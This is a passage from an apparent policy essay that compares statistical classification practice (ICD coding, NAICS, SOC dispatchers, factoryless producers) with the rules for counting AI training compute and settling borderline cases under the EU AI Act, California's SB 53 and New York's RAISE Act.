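Rule 3 overrides the General Principle when the selected condition is "obviously a direct consequence of another reported condition" in either part of the certificate. The coder then selects that other condition.

Suppose the doctor writes only pneumonia in Part I and lists a stroke in Part II. The General Principle selects pneumonia as the cause of death. The coder then checks whether the coding instructions treat pneumonia as an obvious consequence of a stroke. If they do, the death counts as a stroke death; otherwise it remains a pneumonia death.

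ICD-9 had a similar rule, but under ICD-10 coders treat pneumonia as a consequence of a much wider range of conditions. They therefore attribute more deaths to cancers, strokes, complications of diabetes and a few heart diseases. Anderson and colleagues list influenza and pneumonia among the leading causes of death with a substantial break in trend between 1998 and 1999. A user who compared only the two lists of categories would have found pneumonia in both and had no reason to expect a drop in the deaths attributed to it.

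The broader rule is defensible because pneumonia often kills people already weakened by another illness, and health officials may learn more from the earlier illness. But the old count was arguably more useful for estimating how many deaths a pneumonia vaccine might prevent.

### Decision tables and the remaining fifth

American officials code most death certificates with software. One program turns the words on a certificate into a code for each condition. A second looks up those codes in decision tables, which record facts such as whether one condition can cause another, and selects the underlying cause. Two certificates with the same codes in the same positions always get the same result. Officials can also change a rule by editing the tables. ICD-9 allowed only a few kinds of cancer to be treated as consequences of HIV infection, for example, while ICD-10 allows any kind.

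When officials recoded the deaths of 1996, the coding programs rejected about 20 percent of the 2,314,690 records. Staff set aside more than 450,000 for manual coding and finished 13,703 of them in time for the preliminary results. The programs rejected some records because they did not recognise the doctor's wording. For others, nobody had programmed the relevant rules, or the death needed careful examination, as with maternal deaths, complications of surgery and harmful effects of drugs.

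The rejected fifth of the records included a disproportionate share of the deaths that health officials particularly want to understand, and the study had too few of these deaths to publish results for them. Software that handles 80 percent of cases may therefore handle few of the important ones.

An AI regulator would count tens of models, not millions of deaths, so it could examine every one by hand. It would still need written rules, because otherwise its staff would reach different totals for similar models.

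### The arithmetic of training compute

A training compute figure depends on the counting rules as much as a coder's choice of cause does, although the figure is a sum of several amounts and the coder chooses one cause from several. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad dataset.

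The usual estimate for that stage is 6 × parameters × training tokens, with two of the six operations going into the prediction and four into the correction. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore uses

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, putting the full trillion into the formula gives a figure 20 times too high.

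Developers also continue training after the first stage. Suppose this developer uses another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It also uses 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate synthetic data, training material written by a model. If that model has 400 billion parameters and needs two operations per parameter for each token, this is enough to generate about 1.9 trillion tokens. The amounts are illustrative, but they show how much the total depends on the counting rule.

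| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The same, plus the synthetic data the developer kept (one sample in ten) | 8.95 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The same, plus all the synthetic data, including discarded samples | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| All of this, plus the training of the model that wrote the data (3.6 × 10²⁵) | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

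The highest total is about seven times the lowest, although the model's abilities are the same in every row.

### What the European Commission counts

The preamble to the EU AI Act says that cumulative compute includes the compute used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as generating synthetic data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detailed rules. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

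Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, reports no change to one of the guidelines' main figures, the 10²³ FLOP used to identify general-purpose models. (It dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission issued them on 18 July 2025.) The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026.

As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. This includes the compute for discarded samples. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, since it needed all of them to find the 10. A provider that merges several models, or starts from an existing one, also counts the compute that went into the earlier models. Under these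 rules, the total for the 70-billion-parameter model is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

The Commission lets providers leave out:

- the writing of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell from other public data;
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work, such as "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses;
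- research that improved the model only through what people learned from it, including failed experiments;
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from, a method known as distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning.

Most of these exclusions make the count easier, but two have odd results. If the developer in the example published its synthetic data, it could leave out 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would drop below the threshold without changing the model. The exclusion for parent models leaves out the largest amount in the table, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although much of the smaller model's ability may come from the larger one. Drafters can justify that exclusion because a developer may not know how much compute another company used to train a parent model. They could still require developers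 to report that a model had such a parent.

The guidelines also use "training compute" in two senses. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a provider uses the cumulative count above. For other models, it counts only compute that directly contributed to changing the parameters, which excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. A provider whose model is near 10²⁵ therefore has to do the cumulative count first to find out whether the narrower one applies.

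### Hardware records and the 30 percent margin

A provider can work from its hardware records instead of using the formula. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for a total of 370,000 chip-hours. At half the peak speed, this comes to about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

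The two methods can give different totals. To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. The Commission excludes these repeated calculations, but a record of chip use may include them. Repeating all the calculations that produce each prediction would add two operations to the usual six and raise pre-training in the example from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With reinforcement learning, the total would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP even without synthetic data.

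The Commission accepts any method if the provider judges its estimate to be accurate within 30 percent. For a reported 1.03 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.34 × 10²⁵. The synthetic data that took the model over the threshold makes up 15 percent of the total, half the permitted error. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold, and a developer in that range has a reason to prefer assumptions that lower the estimate.

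A provider must estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it must keep monitoring the figure. A stricter rule would require notification whenever the upper end of the range is above 10²⁵. That would bring in more models that are actually below the threshold, but at this stage their developers would only have to submit some calculations.

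Compute used to update a model after it goes on sale still counts toward its total. The European Commission says in its online FAQ that it treats all versions from one large pre-training run by the same provider as one model, whatever names the provider sells them under. It chose this rule because nobody has yet found a good boundary between minor and major changes. Suppose a model starts at 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its developer uses another 5 × 10²³ on each update. The third update brings the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵ and moves the model into the systemic-risk category.

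### What California leaves open

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total under SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. The statute is much less detailed than the European guidelines.

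| Item | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Count | Count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Writing private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Not stated |
| Writing public synthetic data | Leave out | Not stated |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Leave out | Not stated |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | Leave out | Not stated |
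| Permitted error | 30 percent | Not stated |

If every amount in the worked example were ten times larger, the total would be 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without the compute used to write the synthetic data and 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP with it. The model would be a frontier model in California only if writing that data was part of the "original training run". A lawyer could argue that it was, because the run could not have happened without the data, or that it was not, because the developer produced the data before the run began.

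No California official has clear authority to settle this in advance. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation, among other changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The decision probably rests with the legislature or a court.

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

A company that adapts someone else's model may become the legal provider of a new one. The Commission's test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the Commission presumes a significant effect when the modification uses more than one third as much compute as the original model's training.

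For the model at 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A bank that fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of its own documents uses 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰, or 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is about 0.04 percent of the original compute, so the bank does not become a provider. It would have to train on more than 8 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. A company that used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed it and would have to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company's documentation would need to cover only its own changes and the new training data.

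The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same new data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would cover small changes to large models and miss large changes to small ones. California's SB 1047 would have used a fixed limit, treating a covered model as a distinct one after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, had also proposed fixed limits of 3 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

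If a modifier does not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the limit is one third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. If the original model took 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a company that knows this figure can use about 2.9 × 10²⁴ to modify the model before becoming a provider, while one that neither knows the figure nor can estimate it can use only about a ninetieth as much. Original developers could prevent this problem by publishing the figure.

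The final rule also has a gap that the AI Office's earlier proposal would have closed. If a second company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to that same model, the total rises to 1.08 × 10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the second company has added only 23 percent, so it does not count as a provider, and the original developer did not make the change. Under the earlier proposal, the second company would have become a provider because the combined total passed 10²⁵. The Commission could still act by designating the model or by finding that the change was significant, since the one-third rule is only indicative.

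The one-third rule is based on the reasonable expectation that this much extra compute will change a model significantly. But fine-tuning with only about 1 percent of the original compute can also change a model greatly, as Heim and Koessler concede. The Commission accepts that few modifications would meet its criterion today and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The rule works well for sparing ordinary businesses paperwork, but a regulator should not rely on it to find dangerous modifications.

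### What a usable rulebook contains

The list of inclusions should go through development stage by stage, so that two people with the same records reach the same total. It also needs a default for methods not yet invented. The Commission's default is to count whatever contributes to the model's capabilities, which suits a threshold meant to serve as a proxy for capability.

Each exclusion should come with its reason. The Commission, for example, explains that it excludes diagnostic tests because they do not improve the model, so a developer with a new kind of diagnostic test can work out that it need not count the compute the test uses. Without the reason, the developer would have to guess or ask.

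The rulebook should give error margins as percentages and specify how to treat an estimate whose range includes the threshold. It should also specify which parameters to use in the formula for a mixture-of-experts model, and whether to correct hardware records for repeated calculations.

The Commission already expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and to give the total to two significant figures when they notify. They should also record the amount for each stage separately, so that they can recalculate the total if a rule changes. The study of American death certificates shows why corrections should be made to the underlying records too. Officials left about 40,000 records out of the comparison, mostly because the cause of death was still under investigation when the certificate first arrived. They had later corrected the final statistics but not the files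 that the coding software read, so the software could not recode those deaths properly.

Finally, a rulebook needs worked examples. The Commission has published several on what makes a model general-purpose. In one, a model is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech. It exceeds the 10²³ FLOP criterion and produces text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is the only task it does well.

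The Commission also calculates the compute of eight real, unnamed models. A model with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with only 600 million used more, 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens. The Commission used these examples to set the 10²³ criterion. It had proposed a lower figure during its consultation, but raised it after deciding that some of its earlier examples, models that non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

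None of the eight calculations includes reinforcement learning or synthetic data, and the largest total, 6.5 × 10²³, is far below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. The most useful addition would be a few full counts close to that threshold, including one with discarded synthetic data, one with merged models and one in which a later update takes the total above it.

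## Deciding borderline cases

Even careful counting rules leave some disputed cases that somebody has to decide. American officials have argued for years over whether a company without a factory can be a manufacturer, and whether an emergency dispatcher is an office worker. Both disputes left a public record of the arguments, the evidence and the officials' reasons.

### Manufacturers without factories

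A company may design a phone, hire another company to build it, and sell it under its own name. Statisticians use the term "factoryless goods producer" for a business that contracts out all the physical work. The Economic Policy Institute's *A Step in the Right Direction* gives Apple and Nike as examples and reports that American statistics placed most such businesses in wholesale trade or in the management of companies.

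The interagency committee that maintains NAICS recommended counting factoryless goods producers as manufacturers. *A Portrait of US Factoryless Goods Producers* (Kamal, 2023) dates the first public notice to 12 May 2010. *Identifying Factoryless Goods Producers in the U.S. Statistical System* (Edgar, Esposito and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the committee's definition. Such a business owns no production facilities and does none of the physical work. It owns the rights to the design, arranges the capital, labour and materials, and owns and sells the finished product. It need not own the materials. Officials put off applying the rule until the 2017 edition because agencies first had to find a way to identify these businesses.

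Supporters argued that such a business differs from an ordinary wholesaler, which buys goods that somebody else decided to make. Agencies were also coding these businesses inconsistently, so their figures disagreed. Edgar and colleagues cite an estimate by Bernard and Fort that the change would have moved between 431,000 and 1,934,000 workers from wholesale trade to manufacturing in 2007. Bernard and Fort had to use a definition under which the business took some part in manufacturing, which the committee's definition ruled out.

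When the Office of Management and Budget asked for comments in May 2014, it received more than 26,000, and over 40 members of Congress signed letters raising objections. The Economic Policy Institute's *OMB Should Withdraw Proposed Revisions to U.S. Manufacturing and Trade Statistics* argued that classifying factoryless goods producers as manufacturers would artificially raise manufacturing output and employment. The change would also have moved trade in goods built by contractors such as Foxconn, which assembles Apple's products in China, from goods to services, shrinking both the reported goods deficit and the services surplus. The consumer group Public Citizen also submitted *Comments Concerning the Proposed Reclassification of “Factoryless Goods Producers” in Manufacturing* (2014).

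Makers of machined parts based their objection on the classification's own rules. PMPA's *Withdrawing proposal for a Factoryless Goods Producer Classification in NAICS 2017* points out that NAICS codes an establishment by its primary activity, and argues that an establishment that produces nothing is primarily a wholesaler. Supporters of the proposal could answer that organising production is also an activity, and that wholesalers do not do it. The principle of grouping businesses by production process does not settle which side is right.

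The Census Bureau could not identify the businesses that the definition covered. It added three questions to its 2007 economic census and never published the answers. In 2012 it asked establishments in every manufacturing and wholesale industry about buying contract manufacturing services. According to Kamal, only 61 percent of wholesale and 58 percent of manufacturing establishments answered the question. Some respondents reported total shipments instead of contract work. Even after interviewing respondents, the researchers had trouble deciding which establishments met the definition.

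The Office of Management and Budget withdrew the proposal in August 2014, saying the questions did not give "accurate and reliable identification and classification". Public pressure may have hastened the decision, but the questions' failure was enough to justify it. A year later the office asked agencies to keep studying whether a reliable method was feasible.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics then tried a longer form, with 14 questions, which did little better. Many respondents who controlled the design of their products said they did not control the intellectual property, because they thought the question was about patents. Bakers and machine shops did not think of their work as manufacturing. In the second of two mailings, a strict reading of the criteria identified 6 factoryless producers among 314 respondents, and a looser reading identified 14. The researchers could not settle whether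 to classify the company or the individual location, because a company's headquarters might control the design while one of its locations set the price.

The United Nations Statistics Division's *Note on the complete draft structure of ISIC Rev. 5* (2022), circulated shortly before the revision's adoption, puts a factoryless producer in the manufacturing class it would belong to if it made the goods itself. The previous revision relied on who owned the materials. The new rule also depends on who owns the intellectual property and who oversees production, including quality control. The UN's experts judged a separate category for these businesses unfeasible for now.

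Under this rule, statisticians do not have to separate factoryless producers from ordinary manufacturers, but they still have to separate factoryless producers from wholesalers, which the American questions failed to do. The rule also means the same phone company can be a manufacturer under ISIC and a wholesaler under NAICS. A correspondence table cannot fix this, because it matches whole categories and the two systems classify only some firms in a category differently.

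### Emergency dispatchers

The US occupational classification, the SOC, groups people who answer 911 calls with other dispatchers under "Office and Administrative Support". For the 2018 revision, APCO, an association of public-safety communications staff, asked for the title "Public Safety Telecommunicators" and a move to "Protective Service", according to its campaign page *Ask Your U.S. Representatives to Co-Sponsor the 9-1-1 SAVES Act*. That group includes police officers and firefighters, but also lifeguards and crossing guards.

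The committee that reviews the SOC recommended against both changes in 2016. "The work performed is that of a dispatcher, not a first responder," it explained. It added that most dispatchers are not allowed to talk callers through procedures or give advice, and that they often work in a separate place from first responders, under different supervisors. It also said that separating them from other dispatchers would be confusing.

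APCO replied that the committee had the facts wrong, since APCO's members coach callers through first aid and negotiate with hostage takers. It also argued that the committee was inventing criteria, and it had a point. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024) lists the classification principles, which sort occupations by the work performed and sometimes by the skills or training it needs. The principles do not mention where people work, and they mention who supervises them only for healthcare support workers.

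According to *Reclassification of the Public Safety Telecommunicator*, a fact sheet on the government's 911 website, officials also received 4,466 submissions about dispatchers. The committee gave these less weight than the roughly 1,000 job descriptions it collected from call centres of different sizes, which employers had written for their own purposes. It found that these mostly covered clerical work, such as taking calls and entering information. NENA, another association for 911 staff, acknowledged that the committee had received "limited, largely assertive information".

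The fact sheet now advises call centres to rewrite those descriptions to cover training, decision making and current duties. That is reasonable if the old ones were out of date, but it means that the people who want the new category will write much of the evidence for it. The committee should therefore also observe some shifts.

In November 2017 the Office of Management and Budget adopted the new title but refused the move. NPSTC's *NENA Expresses Disappointment at OMB Job Classification Decision* records that the office overruled its committee only on the title.

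The dispatchers wanted recognition, which they hoped would help with recruitment and retention. They did not expect a pay rise to follow directly, and APCO states that reclassification would not by itself change how federal wage and overtime law treats them. NENA wanted statistics that would support research on the job's effects on health. This research argument best fits the purpose of a statistical classification, but dispatchers already have their own detailed code, so a researcher with detailed data can study them whichever broad group they are in. Reclassification would help research mainly where data are available only for the broad groups.

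States can grant some of the practical benefits without changing the SOC. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Passes National Legislation Officially Recognizing 9-1-1 Operators*, Senator Maria Cantwell says a 2022 change in Washington State brought in statewide training and certification and improved retention. A Pennsylvania law gives dispatchers recognition and wider access to services, according to the public employees' union AFSCME (2026).

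The federal government has not yet decided whether to reclassify dispatchers. The June 2024 notice that began the 2028 revision asked specifically for comments on them. In response, APCO argued that the job had changed since 2017 because dispatchers now receive live video from callers and do more crisis counselling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* schedules the final structure for 2027 but gives no date for publishing the committee's recommendations. On 24 July 2026, Fitzpatrick and Torres (2026), two members of the House, urged the Office of Management and Budget to reclassify dispatchers and asked for a timetable.

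Congress may decide how to classify dispatchers before the office does. In July 2024, a House committee weakened an earlier bill so that, APCO complained, the office would only have to consider reclassifying them. The *Enhancing First Response Act*, which the Senate passed in September 2025, would order the office to reclassify them within 30 days of enactment. According to APCO, supporters were still asking the Speaker in July 2026 to bring the bill to the House floor.

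In its findings, the bill describes the SOC as "designed and maintained solely for statistical purposes" but also gives recognition of dispatchers' lifesaving work as a reason to change it. If it passes, people in other occupations will have reason to take their cases to Congress too. Industries already lobby through their representatives. For example, Tenney and Pocan (2026) wrote *Request to Update NAICS Classifications to Reflect the Modern Printing Industry* on behalf of the Congressional Printing Caucus.

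### How officials judge proposals

The 2022 review of NAICS shows how officials handle ordinary requests. Of the 63 submissions in 2020, 14 asked for a new sector or new industries for remanufacturing. Others wanted categories for vegan businesses, compost makers, aerial firefighting or pharmacy benefit management. The committee had already decided to make only changes that would significantly improve the classification, because every change costs agencies money and breaks the continuity of their data.

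The Office of Management and Budget's usual reasons for refusing a new industry are that it would have been too small in the United States or that the proposal did not define it by its production process. The committee answered some other requests with product categories or clearer definitions. It did not consider how a code would affect a business's taxes, contracts or regulation, because non-statistical uses "play no role" in revising NAICS. The SOC has the same policy.

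A petition from the American Rental Association (2025) is an example of a well-prepared case. Companies that rent out tents, stages and tables for events share code 532289, "All Other Consumer Goods Rental", with companies that rent out pianos and household carpets. The association proposed a definition for a separate industry and listed what it would exclude. It described a distinct production process, in which workers obtain permits, put up large structures and take them down. It also reported that the industry had about 6,000 companies, 132,000 workers and $4.8 billion of revenue in 2023. Formal-wear rental, which had less revenue ($4.0 billion), already had its own code.

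The association complained that the committee had rejected dozens of proposals in 2022 largely because they would have meant renumbering the classification or renegotiating agreements with Canada and Mexico. It therefore offered fallback options, including a six-digit industry, which the United States can create alone. For companies that rent silverware to both households and events, the association borrowed from an earlier ruling on brew pubs, which the committee had coded by whether they primarily served alcohol or meals.

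Its weaker arguments concerned pandemic relief, government contracts and bank loans. These may matter most to its members, but the committee says it ignores such considerations.

The petition may have partly succeeded. The U.S. Women's Chamber of Commerce's *Take Action* reports that the proposed 2027 edition would split 532289 into new codes. It does not describe what the new codes cover, so a separate code for event rental is likely but not certain. Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) lists no substantive change to the rental sector, which is consistent with a split made only in the American version. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August 2026.

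Some event-rental companies could lose access to government contracts because of the recognition they asked for. According to the chamber, 532289 is on the list of industries in which the government may reserve contracts for women-owned firms, but the new codes are not.

The statisticians' grounds for refusal do not all carry over to AI law.

| Ground for refusing a category | Reason in statistics | Weight in an AI law |
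|---|---|---|
| Too few cases | Agencies could not publish reliable figures without exposing individual firms | Low: a single dangerous model can justify a duty |
| Wrong criterion | Mixed criteria make totals hard to interpret | Moderate: a law can add a criterion if it does so openly |
| No reliable way to identify members | Respondents and officials reach different answers | High: companies could not tell whether they must comply |
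| Disrupts data or agreements | Users lose a series; partners must renegotiate | Moderate: companies have to redo their compliance work |

### Software that infers but is not AI

The EU's definition of an AI system depends on whether the system infers how to generate its outputs, which leaves a wide borderline. In February 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on the definition. Like its guidelines on general-purpose models, they are not binding. They describe four kinds of software that fall outside it:

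- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, such as a program that allocates bandwidth on a satellite network;
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or charting sales;
- systems based on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions with rules its programmers wrote;
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's sales from the average of past sales.

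The last three are fairly easy to apply. Optimisation is harder. Here the guidelines mention linear and logistic regression, statistical methods that fit a formula to past data. The Commission accepts that such methods can infer, but excludes them when they do no more than basic data processing. It suggests that many years of use is one sign of this.

The Act's definition does not mention a method's age. Like the SOC committee when it considered where dispatchers sit, the Commission reached a plausible result using a criterion that is not in the text. It had a practical reason, since a literal reading of "infers" could cover a great deal of ordinary statistics. But a court need not accept the exclusion.

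The uncertainty matters most in lending. A bank that scores loan applicants with logistic regression uses an old and simple method for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk. The method also learns from past examples, and the same guidelines treat such learning as a typical AI technique. The passage on optimisation does not clearly cover the bank's program. A worked example on credit scoring would help more companies than the one about satellites.

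### New York's clause on distilled models

New York tried to settle another kind of borderline case by rule. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one with far less compute. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, therefore also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million.

Suppose a laboratory spends $8 million and 2 × 10²⁴ operations on a small version of its largest model. The small version would have been a frontier model under the original text, but it is not one under the amended law because it uses only a fiftieth of the required compute.

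The clause covered less than it seemed to, because the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A small company that distilled a rival's model for $8 million would have had no duties, so the clause would mainly have covered large laboratories' own smaller models. Those models are in wide use, but a developer already subject to the law for its largest model might have covered its smaller ones with the same safety framework.

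It would also have been difficult to apply. The act defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Text written by large models is now common online, so many developers train on some of it without meaning to copy anything. Officials would have had to decide how much of this text a developer could use before it counted as distillation, and how similar the two models' capabilities had to be. A questionnaire to developers would probably have had the same problems as the Census Bureau's questions about contract manufacturing.

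Removing the clause gave New York and California the same category, which helps companies that must comply with both laws. But it left New York with no way to cover a capable distilled model below the threshold. The EU also leaves the parent model's training out of the compute count, but the Commission can designate the smaller model individually.

### Rebuttal and designation in the EU

The EU AI Act allows exceptions to its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model exceeds it may argue, when notifying the Commission, that the model "exceptionally" poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

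A developer might have a plausible rebuttal for a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP only to predict the weather, if the model counted as general-purpose at all. It might also have one for a chatbot whose training went badly. The developer could show that the chatbot's test results were far below those of the leading models, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

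That comparison makes rebuttal easier as the most advanced models improve. The largest known training run in mid-2026 used about 50 times the 10²⁵ threshold, so a new model just above the threshold may well be far behind the leaders. If many developers can make the same argument, their cases are no longer exceptional, and the Commission should raise the threshold instead of hearing them one at a time. Before raising it, the Commission should check that the models lack dangerous abilities.

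The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A designation should therefore become public. The Act does not require the Commission to publish rebuttals or its answers to them, so a developer could win its case without its competitors learning why.

The rules on general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, so an older law with the same structure, the EU's Digital Markets Act, gives a better idea of how such powers work in practice. It presumes that an online service is a "gatekeeper" service above certain thresholds for revenue and users. The company can rebut this presumption under a provision worded almost the same as the one in the AI Act. In September 2023 the Commission accepted the companies' rebuttals for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. In February 2024,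 after investigations of about five months, it also decided against designating Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services. Two months later it designated Apple's iPad operating system, although it had not met all the numerical thresholds.

Companies can also lose, as ByteDance, TikTok's owner, did when it failed to persuade the Commission. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision in July 2024. Both powers are therefore usable. But these services change slowly, whereas a developer might replace an AI model before a five-month investigation of it ended.

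### Case-by-case decisions or a finer rule

Whether to write a finer rule depends largely on how many cases it would settle. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule on distilled models takes 600 staff-days to draft, consult on and defend, and cuts the work on each disputed model from 60 staff-days to 10. The rule would save time only after 12 disputes. If new training methods made it obsolete after two years, it would have to apply to at least six disputes a year to recover the time spent on it.

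Individual decisions suit general-purpose models well because few are likely to need one. Perhaps a few dozen models pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, and only some of their developers will have anything to contest. The relevant facts can also differ between cases. For example, a model may be distilled from another, have a narrow purpose or have an unusual number of users. But thousands of companies have to apply the definition of an AI system to products the Commission will never examine, so they need rules and examples they can use themselves.

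Individual decisions are riskier under a law like California's, where the threshold is the only test and no official has clear authority to decide doubtful cases. A legislature that wants such decisions has to create that authority and specify what evidence counts and how soon an answer is due.

It should also require published reasons. The event-rental association could answer likely objections in advance because the NAICS committee had published numbered replies to earlier petitioners. The SOC committee had stated in writing that dispatchers give no advice, so APCO could dispute that claim. Without published reasons, a developer cannot tell whether the regulator treated a similar model the same way, and the regulator's own staff may not remember. A short notice could give the deciding criterion and the kind of evidence behind it, while leaving out trade secrets and details of dangerous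 abilities.

Published decisions also show when a general rule is needed. If the Commission accepted the same argument from three developers, it could adopt a general exclusion on that basis, so that later developers would not have to make the argument again.

An appeal gives the losing side an alternative to lobbying the legislature. The dispatchers could comment on a draft decision, but once it was final they could only wait a decade for the next revision or lobby Congress. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. It can also challenge the original decision in the EU courts, but ByteDance's case took eight months even under an expedited procedure. For models that developers update every few weeks, an internal review by officials who did not make the original decision, and who had to finish within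 about a month, would be more useful than either.

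## Scheduling revisions and moving laws to the new version

Agencies often put off a disputed category until the next scheduled revision, so the schedule determines how long a poor category stays in use. Frequent revision keeps a classification current, but it also interrupts statistical series and forces everyone who uses the codes to change forms, software and contracts more often. NAICS, its Canadian version and ICD-11 handle this conflict differently.

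### The NAICS five-year cycle

The United States revises NAICS for years ending in 2 and 7. According to Dorsett (2022), in *North American Industry Classification System (NAICS)*, the three countries negotiate the detailed dates before each cycle begins. The 2027 revision has gone through these steps in the United States:

1. In December 2024, the Office of Management and Budget called for proposals and allowed 60 days. Each proposal had to describe the activity, its production process, and any special skills and equipment. It also had to document the industry's size and growth.
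2. The Economic Classification Policy Committee reviewed the proposals. The committee only advises, and the office has the final say, as a Bureau of Labor Statistics presentation explains.
3. The committee negotiated with Canada and Mexico over changes to the levels that the countries share, which usually run down to the fifth digit. Each country controls its own sixth digit.
4. On 13 July 2026, the office published the committee's recommendations. PilieroMazza (2026), a law firm, reports that they would apply to data for periods from 1 January 2027.
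5. The public could comment until 12 August.
6. The committee then makes its final recommendations and the office decides. It planned to publish the new classification by the end of 2026, but does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

Many of the changes are small. For example, one would remove the word "gasoline" from the industry title "Motor Vehicle Gasoline Engine and Engine Parts Manufacturing" (MacIntyre, 2026, *Auto Care Association Regulatory Update*).

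The office limited the revision from the start, stating in its call for proposals that the committee did not intend to open the whole structure to substantial change. Cost and continuity again counted against new categories.

By the last comment period, the committee has settled most of the revision. In the previous round, the Office of Management and Budget received 29 comments on the committee's recommendations, and the committee changed some index entries in response but no codes or titles. Anyone who wants a different category needs to argue for it at the first step, about two years before the new edition.

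An industry that misses one edition must wait five years for the next. In 2018 Congress told the Commerce and Agriculture departments to work together on industry codes for biobased products. The office declined to create most of those industries for 2022, then asked specifically about the "bioeconomy" when it called for 2027 proposals. Biofuels Digest's *NCGA pushes for bio classifications in NAICS* (2026) reports that the committee has again recommended leaving such changes out, and that the National Corn Growers Association has asked the office to reconsider. If the office agrees with its committee, the next regular opportunity is the 2032 edition, 14 years after Congress acted.

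The time between the final decision and the first day of the new edition has also become shorter.

| Edition | Final decision published | Days before 1 January of the edition's year |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 16 January 2001 | 350 |
| 2007 | 16 May 2006 | 230 |
| 2012 | 17 August 2011 | 137 |
| 2017 | 8 August 2016 | 146 |
| 2022 | 21 December 2021 | 11 |

A company whose legal duties changed on 1 January would need more than 11 days to prepare. Statisticians can manage with 11 days because they collect and publish most of a year's data after the year has ended.

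### Canada's permanent consultation

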